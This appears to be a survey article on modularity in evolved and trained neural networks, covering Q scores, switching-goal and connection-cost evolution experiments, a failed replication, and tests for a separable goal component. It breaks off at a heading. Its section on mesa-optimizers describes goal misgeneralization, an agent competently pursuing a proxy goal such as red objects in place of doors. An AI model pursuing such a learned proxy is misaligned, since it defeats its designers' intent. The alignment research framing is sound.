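# Modularity in Evolved and Trained Neural Networks, and Whether Goals Occupy a Separate Part

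## What a module is, and what it would mean for a network to keep its goal in one

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that work almost independently of one another. The heart and the liver, for example, do different jobs, and a surgeon can treat one without rebuilding the other. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) describes biological networks, such as those of nerve cells, as organised into "functional, sparsely connected subunits", and adds that there is no consensus on why this organisation evolved. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) names two proposed causes that recur in the simulation literature, which are goals that change over time while sharing the same sub-goals, and penalties on connections.

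Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, raise the same question. Some trained networks also act as though they were pursuing a goal, such as reaching the exit of a maze, which raises the further question of whether the goal is held in a distinct part or spread through the whole network. If it is held in a distinct part, an engineer could in principle find that part and change the goal without teaching the network everything else again. To look for such a part, an experimenter needs workable definitions of both "module" and "goal".

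### Neurons, weights and two ways of making a network

A neural network consists of many simple units, its neurons, and the connections between them. Every connection has a strength, a number called its weight. To process an input, each neuron takes the outputs of the neurons that feed it, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds the results to a constant of its own, and passes the total through a fixed curve:

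aⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ + bⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the neuron's output, or activation, wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, bⱼ is the constant and f is the curve. f is often tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. In a recurrent network the activations also feed back in at the next time step, which gives the network a short-term memory. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations change with every input. A researcher can therefore look for modules in the weights or in the patterns of activation, and may find different modules in each.

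A search procedure, rather than a programmer, sets a network's weights. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random networks, scores each on a task, copies the best with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. It uses only the scores to guide the search. Gradient descent adjusts a single network. It calculates how a slight change in each weight w would alter the error L, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size.

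*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) classes both evolution and gradient descent as local search. Each improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach an excellent design if all the similar designs perform badly. Both could therefore miss a modular network even if it were the best solution to a task. Evolved networks in this literature are often tiny, with few connections, so their wiring diagrams can show modules directly. Networks trained by gradient descent usually connect every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next, so any modules have to be identified from the sizes of the weights.

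### Scoring a division: Q

A module is a part of a network that depends little on the rest and has strong internal connections or does one job. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines structural modularity by whether a network can be divided into subnetworks based on its connectivity. Functional modularity is division based on what each part does.

The usual structural score is Q, which the physicists Newman and Girvan introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. The obvious thing to count is the share of connections that fall inside groups, but that share reaches 100% as soon as one group holds the whole network. Newman and Girvan therefore subtract the share that chance would produce. *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) gives the score as a sum over groups s:

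Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/M − (dₛ/2M)² ]

M is the number of connections in the network, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the total of the connection counts of the group's neurons. The M connections have 2M ends, and dₛ of those ends are at neurons in group s. If the ends were paired at random, a connection would have both ends in the group with a probability of about (dₛ/2M)², which is the chance term.

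Two triangles joined by a single connection form a network of six neurons and M = 7 connections. Each triangle has 3 connections inside it, and its neurons have 2, 2 and 3 connections, so dₛ = 7 and the chance term is (7/14)² = 1/4. Splitting the network into the two triangles gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Treating the whole network as one module gives 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0. Moving one of the two bridging neurons into the wrong group lowers Q to about 0.12, and making every neuron its own group gives about −0.17.

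Q scores one particular division of a network into groups, so a network's score is the highest Q found among its divisions. For g groups of equal size, Q can be at most 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups. Newman and Girvan report that real networks with clear groups typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7. But the search returns a division even for a network with no real groups, and *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) reports that the maximum for a random network can be very high. A raw Q therefore means little unless it is compared with the Q of random networks. Qm, a rescaled version from the biologists Kashtan and Alon, includes this comparison by setting the level of random networks at 0 and the highest reachable level at 1. Q in the form above also treats weak and strong connections alike, so work on densely connected trained networks often uses the normalized cut,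 or n-cut, which is low when little weight crosses between groups.

### Why structure and function come apart

To find out what a part does, researchers disable it and see which abilities suffer, a procedure called ablation. The strongest result is a double dissociation, in which disabling one part harms only one ability and disabling another part harms only a different ability. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor for a fuller list of properties that functional modules should have, including separate modifiability (damage to one leaves the others working) and information encapsulation (each has limited access to information outside itself).

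A network with a high Q can still fail such tests. The first version of Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021) connected two recurrent halves of 100 neurons each, dense inside, with an adjustable fraction p of the possible connections running between them. Each half received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit or the other depending on whether the two were both odd or both even, or one of each. The halves could have divided the work cleanly, with each recognising its own digit and sending the other a single bit for odd or even. For this design Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p). At Q = 0.35, which corresponds to about 18% of the possible cross-connections, the halves showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the cross-connections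 in place. The 2025 version used halves of 25 neurons and added an ablation measure, and specialisation was still weak above Q = 0.4. It was stronger when neurons and cross-connections were scarce, and weaker when the two digits tended to match. These are toy networks, so the results do not show how often a high Q occurs without specialisation in larger ones.

Two abilities can also occupy separate subspaces when no division of the neurons separates them. A subspace is a set of directions in a layer's activity, and each direction may involve many neurons. Suppose one ability depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and another depends on their difference. Disabling either neuron harms both abilities, but removing the "sum" direction from the activity harms only the first.

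Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found that tasks can be partly separate in subspaces of a recurrent network's activity even when they aren't separate at the level of neurons. They trained networks on eleven small cognitive tasks and compared two unrelated ones: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with tanh neurons, disabling the neurons most specialised for each task gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00, because the collateral damage cancelled any selective effect. Saha and colleagues then trained a change of coordinates that gathered what each task needs into its own block, set one block to zero at every time step, and converted back. The score rose to 0.37 with rotations alone and to 0.47 with a freer class of linear maps. Networks with softplus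 neurons, whose output stays near zero for strongly negative inputs, already scored 0.59 when single neurons were disabled. A search over coordinate changes has more freedom to find a separation than a search over neurons, so the test on held-out data is important. Even 0.47 is only a partial separation. But anyone who looks for a goal only among groups of neurons could miss one that sits in a subspace.

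### What training optimises and what the network pursues

The training objective is the quantity that training optimises, such as the error that gradient descent reduces or the score an evolutionary algorithm uses to select parents. A trained network may not pursue that quantity itself. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is "optimized" to do from what it "optimizes" for, if it optimizes for anything. In their example, people designed a bottle cap to hold water in, but the cap does not search for ways to do so, so it has a purpose but no goal.

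Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that runs such a search a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion the mesa-objective. Training selects networks by their output on the training tasks, so any criterion that produces the right output there will do. They imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, but they lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors and red objects. If the agent competently heads for the red objects in that maze, it shows what later work calls goal misgeneralization.

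They also define a behavioural objective, the one an observer would infer from behaviour alone. Every object has one, even a bottle cap. Behaviour is also a poor guide to an agent's goal because an observer who sees only the agent's route cannot tell a wrong aim from a wrong belief. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, an agent in a grid world may miss its target while acting sensibly on a mistaken map.

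*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes two properties of goals. First, goals control behaviour by steering an agent towards actions likely to achieve them. Second, they combine with other goals ("run the marathon" and "avoid injury" make "run the marathon without getting injured") and with new knowledge about the world. The second property limits how isolated a goal component could be, since the component must at least exchange information with whatever holds that knowledge.

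### Two pictures of where the goal lies

Hubinger and colleagues supply the first picture. Their optimizer searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They do not expect every network to work this way. Simple rules play perfect tic-tac-toe, and a network of well-tuned heuristics needs no objective inside it at all. Their argument for when search wins is a small model. Training has a fixed amount P of optimisation effort to spend and must prepare the network for N situations that each need different behaviour. If it spends f(x) on giving the network the capacity for x units of search at run time, every situation receives

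(P − f(x))/N + x

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while x counts in full in each situation, so varied environments favour networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifying assumptions. They also warn that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not an agent inside it. An objective can be explicit without being separate, because the same weights that encode it might also encode the search or the map.

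Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who was then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), proposed the rival picture, shard theory, as an account of human values. In CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), values are "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards formed and particular contexts activate. When a friend's smile triggers a person's reward centre, for example, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to spend time with the friend, and those thoughts then influence decisions in similar situations. According to the *shard theory* entry on the forum LessWrong, reinforcement also strengthens the circuits that implement a shard in an artificial network, and shards make up an "appreciable fraction" of the network.

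Pope and Turner's account starts with reflexes, such as reaching for a juice pouch when one comes into view, in which a single circuit contains both the want and the know-how. Later, shards in effect bid for plans, using a shared model of the world rather than acting as small agents with their own. Pope and Turner present much of this mechanism as speculation about brains, and extending it to artificial networks is a further conjecture. The two pictures can overlap, because a shard could itself be a module, in which case a network would have many small goal components that take turns. The picture that excludes a goal component has many drives that depend on context and share their circuits with skills, which is what "spread out" means from here on.

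### Four tests for a goal component

A goal component is a distinct part of a network that determines what the network pursues and can be changed without damaging its skills. A candidate should pass four tests: researchers can locate it, changing it redirects the network's behaviour, the network keeps its skills after the change, and removing it eliminates the goal but leaves the skills.

To locate the part that holds the goal, researchers must find a limited set of weights, neurons or directions whose state determines the goal across many situations. Reading the goal from the activations is not enough, because a network can carry information that it never uses. If goals are spread out, researchers should find either many parts, with different ones mattering in different situations, or one part that stops working outside the setting where they found it.

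Redirection means that editing the part makes the network pursue a new target that researchers chose in advance. The network should also pursue it competently, using what it already knows about its surroundings. If the goal is instead spread across the network, the edit might change its behavior in some contexts while it keeps pursuing the old target in others, or weaken its pursuit of the old target without starting pursuit of the new one. An agent that heads for a different corner after an edit may have a new goal, or it may have the same goal and a false belief about where the target is. Researchers can distinguish the two by moving the target or changing the map and watching whether the agent adapts.

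Measuring a network's skills before and after the edit that redirected it shows whether they survived. If goals and skills share circuits, an edit large enough to change the goal should also damage the skills, and an edit small enough to preserve the skills should hardly change the goal. Reporting only that the goal changed, or only that the skills survived, therefore doesn't show whether the two are separate.

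Testing whether removing part of a network removes its goal requires a score that separates the goal from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers one, on which 0 is the performance of a baseline that makes no use of the agent's capabilities and 1 is what full use of them would achieve. Suppose the baseline earns 10 points and the agent earns 60, which is what its measured skills should earn. Its score is 1. If its skills still measure 60 after the removal but it earns only 10, the score falls to 0, and the removal has taken away the goal. If its skills instead fall to a level worth 20 points and it earns 20, the score is still 1, and the removal has reduced its ability. If the goal is spread across the network, the removal will probably reduce ability or eliminate a single drive while the others persist.

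*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or by probing internal states, and that the internal approach has trouble with demarcation. The objection has some force, since the experimenter decides which targets count as alternatives and which abilities count as skills. The four tests make those choices explicit but do not remove them, and a part that passes for two locations in one maze gives evidence about those two locations only. The tanh networks of Saha and colleagues looked undivided until someone searched in the right coordinates, so a failed search for a goal component is weak evidence that none exists. The evidence is stronger when the search covered subspaces as well as neurons.

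## Simulated evolution when the goal keeps switching

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) explain in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that simulated evolution of neural networks, hardware and software usually produces non-modular designs, for two reasons. These designs far outnumber the modular ones that solve the same task, and they usually score a little better. Starting the search from a modular design helps only briefly, because so many mutations connect one module to another that at least one almost always raises the score. Yet animals also evolved, and they are modular, so natural evolution presumably involves some condition that the simulations left out.

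Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, biologists at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, proposed that the missing condition is a changing goal. Kashtan's thesis gives the example of an animal that needs to eat, move and mate, and must combine these functions differently in different conditions. Most simulations keep the same goal throughout. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), they repeatedly switched between goals that combine the same sub-problems in different ways, a scheme they called modularly varying goals. They tried it on logic circuits and small neural networks.

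### Logic circuits

The circuits consisted of NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Enough of these gates, wired together the right way, can compute any logical function. Mutations changed the wiring, which could include loops, where a gate's output feeds back into an earlier gate.

Each circuit received four bits, X, Y, Z and W, and had to compute

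(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The four bits have 16 possible combinations, and a circuit's score depended on how many of the 16 it answered correctly. In the fixed-goal runs this goal never changed. In the other runs, Kashtan and Alon replaced the AND with an OR after 20 generations, put the AND back after another 20, and so on. Both goals need the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine the results.

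Under the fixed goal, 36 of 50 runs produced a perfect circuit, and the circuits had a Qm of 0.12. Under switching goals, all 50 runs succeeded, with a Qm of 0.54.

The formula for Qm, the rescaled version of Q, is

Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Qrand is the average score of random networks with the same number of connections at each node, and Qmax is the highest score a network with those connection counts could reach. Suppose a circuit has Q = 0.40. If comparable random circuits average 0.30 and the best possible circuit reaches 0.60, then Qm = 0.10/0.30 ≈ 0.33, so the circuit is a third of the way from the random average to the maximum. If random circuits averaged only 0.15, the same Q would give Qm = 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56. On this scale, the fixed-goal circuits were barely more modular than random ones, while the circuits that evolved under switching goals were a little over halfway to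 the maximum.

Qm measures only structure, but the modules in the circuits also had recognisable functions. In the example that Kashtan and colleagues reproduced in 2009, evolution under a fixed goal produced a compact circuit of 10 gates with no visible modules. Evolution under switching goals produced a circuit of 11 gates in three modules. Two of the modules each computed an XOR, and the third combined their results.

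The standard XOR takes four NAND gates and an AND takes two, so a modular circuit for the AND goal needs 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 gates. That is no more than the tangled circuit that evolved, so when the goal is fixed at AND, the number of tangled alternatives probably does more than their size to keep evolution away from the modular design. An OR takes three NAND gates, which brings the total to 11. When the goal keeps switching, a circuit must also be able to become an OR circuit quickly, which makes the eleventh gate worthwhile.

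Kashtan and Alon subtracted a penalty for extra gates from each circuit's score. The penalty can't explain the modules by itself, because the fixed-goal circuits had the same penalty and their modularity stayed at 0.12. But the experiment doesn't show that switching goals would have produced modules without this mild pressure for small circuits. That qualification has become more important since Clune and colleagues found that penalizing connections can produce modules even when the goal never changes.

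### Unrelated goals, and goals that stop switching

To test whether any change of goal would produce modules, Kashtan and Alon also switched between random goals that shared no sub-problems. No modules evolved, so the modules seen with related goals depended on what those goals had in common. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), researchers outside Alon's group, add in their review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* that random switching did speed up evolution somewhat, but less than switching between goals with shared sub-problems.

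Another control started with circuits that were already modular and held the goal fixed, with a slight pressure for small size. The modules decayed within tens of generations. The switching goal had changed every 20 generations, so the modules could disappear in the time of a few switches. Selection therefore had to keep maintaining modularity in these circuits. Kashtan's thesis describes the modular systems as "sub-optimal". Once the goal stops changing, a lineage no longer benefits from being easy to rewire, and each unnecessary gate slightly lowers its fitness.

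Lorenz and colleagues describe a later variant from Kashtan's group in which the goal varied by location but not over time. Without extinctions, the networks became highly optimised and had no modules. When local populations occasionally died out, modules appeared, and Kashtan's group suggested that modular networks could adapt faster to the emptied niches. The exchange of genome parts between networks was also very important in this variant, though it had not been in the earlier simulations. These results suggest that modularity requires a repeated need to adapt to related goals, and that switching the goal at set intervals is only one way to create that need.

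### The eight-pixel retina

In the second experiment, neural networks evolved to recognise patterns in a picture four pixels wide and two pixels high, where each pixel is either on or off. Each half of the picture may contain an "object", meaning one of a set of patterns that differs slightly between the left and right halves. Under the goal "L AND R", the network must answer yes only when both halves contain an object. Under "L OR R", one object is enough. The task has the same form as the circuit task, with recognising the left and right objects in place of the two XORs.

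The networks had four layers, and signals flowed only forwards. Kashtan and Alon divided a population of 600 networks into "islands". Every 10 generations, they copied the 50 best networks from each island to all the other islands, to replace networks that selection had eliminated.

Networks that evolved under switching goals had a Qm of 0.35, against 0.15 for those that evolved under the fixed goal, and needed fewer generations to solve the task. These modular networks had one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined the two answers. They also contained certain small wiring patterns more often than random networks do, such as the "bifan", in which two neurons each feed the same two other neurons.

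The gap in Qm was about half as wide for the retina networks as for the circuits (0.20 against 0.42). The retina result still matters more for trained networks because, like them, the retina networks have weights, thresholds and layers. It is also the result that other researchers have tried to repeat.

### What changes at a switch

When the goal switches from the AND of two XORs to their OR, a circuit that was perfect for the old goal drops from 100% to 50% correct. AND and OR give different answers whenever exactly one XOR is true, which happens for 8 of the 16 inputs.

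A modular circuit can adapt to the new goal by rewiring two connections. The two XOR modules output a and b. In one wiring that fits the 11-gate design, two gates take their inputs from a and b, and a last gate takes the outputs of those two. For OR, the first gate takes a on both inputs and outputs NOT a, and the second takes b on both and outputs NOT b. The last gate then outputs 0 only when a and b are both 0, which is a OR b. Moving one input of the first gate from a to b, and one input of the second from b to a, changes the result to AND. Both gates now compute a NAND b, and the last gate inverts that into a AND b.

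The two changes can happen one at a time. Starting from the AND wiring, restoring the first gate makes the circuit output a, which is correct for the OR goal on 12 of the 16 inputs, up from 8. Restoring the second gate makes it correct on all 16. Selection can therefore favour each change separately, so a switch every 20 generations leaves a reasonable chance of finding both. A tangled circuit generally has no such short route, because gates that contribute to the final combination also contribute to the XORs.

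In the retina networks the change can be even smaller, affecting only one neuron's threshold, the constant bⱼ in the formula for its activation. If the two modules output +1 for "object" and −1 for "no object", and the output neuron adds them with a weight of 1 each, the sum is −2, 0 or +2. Adding a threshold term of −1 makes the total positive only when both modules detect an object (AND), while adding +1 makes it positive when at least one does (OR).

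Evolution can find such a change quickly. In the version of the task that Clune and colleagues used, a total of exactly 0 counts as a yes, so moving the output neuron's threshold one step, from −1 to 0, turns AND into OR. Under their mutation rules, which are close to those of Kashtan and Alon, every neuron of an offspring has a 1 in 24 chance of having its threshold moved one step up or down. In a population of 1,000 networks that all had the modular design, about 20 offspring per generation would therefore carry this change.

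This small part comes closest to a goal component in these experiments. Researchers can locate it because it consists of a few known wires or one known threshold. Changing it redirects the network to another target that they chose in advance, and the network keeps its skills because both XOR modules or both object detectors work as before. The removal test makes little sense here. Every answer has to pass through this final part, so removing it leaves a network with no output, which is neither a loss of the goal with ability intact nor a loss of ability.

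A larger difference is that the "goal" in these experiments is the scoring rule, which corresponds to the training objective of a trained network. No network contains a record of it or can detect that it has changed. After the switch to OR, a perfect AND circuit keeps computing AND, and the population recovers because mutants with different wiring replace it. Like the bottle cap in Hubinger and colleagues' example, the circuit has a purpose but does not pursue anything. Modularly varying goals can leave the part that depends on the objective small and separate from the shared skills, but mutation and selection rewrite that part, and the running network never does. An agent that pursued a goal in the fuller sense would need to use that part while it acts.

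In one sense, however, the genome does carry information about past goals. *Facilitated Variation*, a later paper from Alon's group, describes "trigger" positions in genomes that evolved under modularly varying goals. A mutation at a trigger changes one module substantially and has little effect on the others. The mutants of such a genome include unusually many designs that would be useful for the goals its ancestors evolved under.

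This information is useful only for future goals that are related to past ones. A circuit with modules for X XOR Y and Z XOR W can be adapted to a number of goals by changing two wires, but it would need new modules for a goal that pairs X with Z and Y with W, because its past goals did not include those sub-problems. The ease of redirecting these networks is therefore evidence only about the family of goals that the experimenters built into the environment.

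### Faster evolution

Switching goals also made evolution faster, which is surprising, since half of the selection in such a run favours a different goal from the one that the experimenter is timing. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, measured the effect. They defined the speed of evolution by the number of generations that a random starting population needs to reach a goal. The speed-up is then

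S = T_FG / T_MVG

where T_FG is the median time under a fixed goal and T_MVG the median time when that goal alternates with related ones. For logic circuits, modularly varying goals gave a speed-up of 95 ± 45. Kashtan and colleagues compared this with three other ways of varying the goal, which gave 45 ± 20, 2.5 ± 2 and less than 1. A value below 1 means that switching made evolution slower than leaving the goal alone.

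These figures support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests, because whether variation helps depends on its kind. Modular variation did best on average of the four schemes, and Kashtan's thesis reports that it was the one that gave a consistent speed-up. One of the three rival schemes also gave a large speed-up, and its range overlaps with that of the modular scheme. Another did almost nothing, and the third did harm.

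Switching goals sped up evolution more when the goals were harder. Across logic-circuit goals of increasing difficulty, the speedup S grew roughly as T_FG, the time needed under a fixed goal, to the power 0.7 (± 0.1). The time under switching goals, T_MVG, is T_FG divided by S, so it grew only as about T_FG to the power 0.3. A goal that takes ten times as long as another under fixed conditions would therefore take only about twice as long under switching. The saving would be very large if this relation held for much harder problems, but it was fitted to small simulated circuits. The proposed explanation is that a population often gets stuck at a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse, and that changing the goal moves the peak and so frees the population.

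An independent test found that switching goals did not speed up evolution in general. In *Testing the effect of varying environments on the speed of evolution*, a master's thesis at the University of Montana, Xiao (2009) ran three evolutionary algorithms on two artificial problems. On NK landscapes, standard test problems in which the value of each position in a string depends on several other positions, evolution was faster with a fixed goal than with switching goals. On the midunitation model, switching helped only a simple hill climber, which keeps any change that improves the score, and only at some string lengths. In the other cases, the fixed goal was faster or the result was inconclusive.

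Xiao's results count against the broad claim that a varying environment speeds up evolution. They are weaker evidence about modularly varying goals, because an NK landscape need not contain separate sub-problems that two goals can share, and Kashtan and colleagues themselves report that unrelated goals rarely help. In more recent simulations, described in AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025), the outcome also depended strongly on which varying environment a population faced.

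To switch the goal between AND and OR, an experimenter has to know beforehand that the task consists of two XORs and a way of combining them. With that knowledge, they could also evolve the two XORs separately and join them by hand. The speed-up is therefore more interesting as an account of nature, where nobody has to design the goals, than as an engineering method. But Clune and colleagues point out that it is unclear how many natural environments change modularly, or whether they change often enough.

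### Two attempts to repeat the retina result

In 2022 a small team new to AI alignment research spent about ten weeks, part-time, trying to reproduce the experiment. They wanted to know whether goals tend to be separate parts of agents, and they hoped that the right training conditions could make goals separate, and so easier to inspect and change. They started with modularly varying goals because these were the leading explanation of modularity in the biological literature.

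They repeated only the retina task, because it was simpler to implement than the logic circuits, and they used a simpler rule for choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon had. The networks came out equally tangled under fixed and switching goals, and changing the mutation rates, population sizes and selection rule made no difference. They said only that the replication had "mostly failed", since they had not copied the original exactly or tried the circuits. They also argued that an effect as general as the one Kashtan and Alon proposed should survive small changes in the set-up.

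Clune and colleagues had used the same task nine years earlier, and their networks did become modular when the goal switched. They were mainly arguing for a rival explanation of modularity, based on connection costs, so they had no stake in confirming this one. They scored networks with plain Q, which can't be compared directly with Qm. Networks that evolved under a fixed goal, with selection for performance alone, had a median Q of 0.18. Under switching goals, at the best switching rate, modularity rose to roughly the level that a connection cost produced, which was 0.42. The effect weakened when the goal switched too slowly.

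| | Kashtan and Alon | Clune and colleagues | The 2022 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 600, on islands | 1,000 | several sizes |
| Choice of parents | selection within islands, with the 50 best copied to the others every 10 generations | the better of two randomly drawn networks, or the less crowded one if they tie | a simpler rule than in 2005, with variants |
| Fixed goal | Qm 0.15 | Q 0.18 | not modular |
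| Switching goals | Qm 0.35 | Q of about 0.4 at the best switching rate | not modular |

Clune and colleagues also found that modules appeared, using a selection scheme that differed from Kashtan and Alon's and had no islands, so the 2005 result does not depend on the exact original procedure. They kept the essentials of the mutation rules. In every generation, a network had a 20% chance of gaining a connection and a 20% chance of losing one, and on average two of its weights moved by one step.

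It is harder to say why the 2022 attempt failed. The rate of switching may be one reason, since modules became scarcer in Clune and colleagues' simulations when the goal changed slowly. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, a later paper that Clune co-wrote, states that the effect appears only at certain frequencies of change and can be absent in other types of network. The method of selection may also matter. Both successful experiments used a method that could preserve variety, since islands usually keep several lineages alive for longer, and the scheme of Clune and colleagues favours the less crowded of two equally good networks. A simpler rule might have let one tangled lineage take over before a modular one appeared. This is a guess, but running the 2005 procedure with and without islands would test it.

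The 2022 team thought its search might be unable to reach the modular solutions. It also suspected that switching back and forth between the same two goals may select a tangled network tuned to that one switch. To avoid this, it proposed drawing each new goal from a large set, so that no goal was repeated but the sub-problems stayed the same.

It also sketched what it called a vague idea for applying this to agents. An agent would learn to move around a small two-dimensional world while its objective kept changing and the navigation skills it needed stayed the same. If modularly varying goals work as Kashtan and Alon proposed, the agent might develop one part that holds the current objective, while the rest handles navigation. The agent would have to adapt to the changing objective during training, by gradient descent or a similar method, so this would test something that the evolved networks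 could not.

The failure mainly weakens the claim that switching goals explain why evolved systems in general are modular. Kashtan and Alon's narrower finding, that switching goals can produce modules, still stands, and a separate group's results on the same task support it. But population sizes, mutation rates and the pace of change vary enormously in nature, so an effect that vanishes when a competent team changes the selection rule is a weak candidate for a general cause. Clune and colleagues themselves write that several forces probably contribute to modularity.

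The logic circuits produced the larger effect, and nobody outside Alon's group seems to have repeated that experiment. Clune and colleagues evolved networks on tasks made of XORs, but they held the goals fixed and varied the connection cost. The 2022 team included the circuit experiment in a public list of suggested projects, and noted that Kashtan still had the original code and was happy to share it.

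## Simulated evolution when connections carry a cost

Switching goals can explain modules only in environments that keep changing in a modular way. Clune and colleagues tested another cause, pressure to save wiring, which can work even when the goal never changes. An animal has to build and maintain every neural connection and spend energy sending signals along it, and long connections also delay the signals. Neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899 have suggested that pressure to save wiring might produce modules as a side effect, even if modules have no advantage of their own. The ability to adapt quickly helps only when the environment changes, whereas a network that saves wiring benefits its owner immediately.

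### The retina task with a price on wiring

Clune and colleagues used Kashtan and Alon's eight-pixel retina and kept the goal at "L AND R" throughout. They tested each network on all 256 possible patterns and measured its performance as the share it got right. Each population evolved for 25,000 generations, with 50 separate runs per condition. In one condition, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. To give the connections lengths, Clune and colleagues fixed the inputs and the output at points on a plane and placed the other neurons wherever the total cost was lowest.

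Connection cost counted in only 25% of the comparisons between networks, chosen at random, because performance presumably matters more in nature. In the other 75%, the better performer won. When connection cost did count, a network won outright if it was at least as good on both performance and cost and better on one of them. If one network performed better and the other had a lower connection cost, the algorithm chose the one with fewer similar rivals.

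| Result after 25,000 generations | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one neuron that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median performance | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The connection cost probably works by removing wiring between the left and right halves of the network while leaving most of the wiring within them. A connection from a left pixel to a neuron that detects right-hand objects does nothing useful, so a mutant that loses it can perform as well as its parent with a lower connection cost. Connections inside a detector are needed, so mutants that lose them perform worse.

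The second and third rows are better evidence of working modules than Q is, but they are less impressive. A connection cost made modules that matched the task common, but in 44% of the runs with a cost, the best split of the network in two still put some left and right inputs in the same module. Clune and colleagues identified the function of neurons from the neurons' outputs and did not disable any, so they did not test for a double dissociation.

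Several controls narrow down the cause. Replacing the cost with a random number for each network did not raise modularity, so a second objective alone isn't enough. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave a Q of 0.36, not significantly different from the 0.42 found with length, although only 10% of runs had a neuron for each half. Shuffling the positions of the inputs gave 0.35, so the modules did not depend on the left pixels lying side by side. Making mutations remove connections up to ten times as often as they added them produced no modules. Random removal, unlike selection on cost and performance together, does not distinguish useful connections from useless ones.

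The effect also appeared on other tasks. With five independent XORs, or with XORs nested inside one another, networks evolved with a connection cost had separate modules for the sub-problems in nearly every run, while networks evolved without one almost never did. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) cites a similar result for the communication networks inside computer chips, where a heavier weight on cost led to more modular designs.

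### Perfect networks at every level of modularity

Clune and colleagues then asked why selection for performance alone misses these networks. They could not check every design, since the retina task allows about 10⁹⁰. Random sampling also failed: the best of more than two billion random networks gave the correct output for only 62 of the 256 patterns. They therefore wrote a search that rewarded networks for performing well and for differing in cost and modularity from those it had already found. After 30 runs, they plotted the best network for each combination of cost and modularity.

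Perfect networks occurred at every level of modularity. A network that answers all 256 patterns correctly can't improve its performance by becoming modular, so selection for performance alone doesn't favor modularity among these networks, but selection for lower connection cost does. Below a connection cost of about 125, perfect networks with lower costs were more modular, and those with the lowest costs were highly modular. Many runs without a connection cost stayed in a region of high-cost, low-modularity networks where even the best made mistakes, which helps explain those runs' median performance of 0.98.

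The map records only the best network in each place, so it shows that modular networks can perform well but not how rare they are. Explaining why evolution nearly always ends up with a tangled network still requires assuming, as Kashtan and colleagues did, that tangled solutions are far more numerous.

### Adapting to a new goal

Networks that evolved with a connection cost also adapted faster when the goal changed. Clune and colleagues collected 50 perfect networks from each condition. For the AND goal, this took 110 runs with the cost and 320 without it. They made 1,000 clones of each network and let them evolve under the other goal, keeping the cost for those that had evolved with it. Adapting from AND to OR took a median of 3 generations with the cost and 65 without it. Adapting from OR to AND took a median of 12 generations with the cost and 222.5 without it.

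Three generations is about what one would expect if most of these networks had a detector for each half and needed only a new threshold in the output neuron. But networks that evolve with a connection cost are also smaller, so evolution has fewer connections to adjust, which could also explain the speed. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) tried to separate these explanations using nested logic problems in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, a follow-up that Clune co-wrote. In one condition, they selected networks for high performance, low connection cost and a *low* modularity score. These networks were no more modular than those selected for performance alone, yet they adapted significantly faster. Mengistu and colleagues attribute the advantage to hierarchy, by which they mean that some neurons influence much more of the network than others do. They concede that sparseness, or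 having few of the possible connections, might account for some or all of it.

A network that quickly takes up a new goal may have a separate part that determines the goal, or it may simply have little wiring to change. Researchers can't tell which is true from the speed of the change unless they also find the part that changed.

### Switching goals and a cost together

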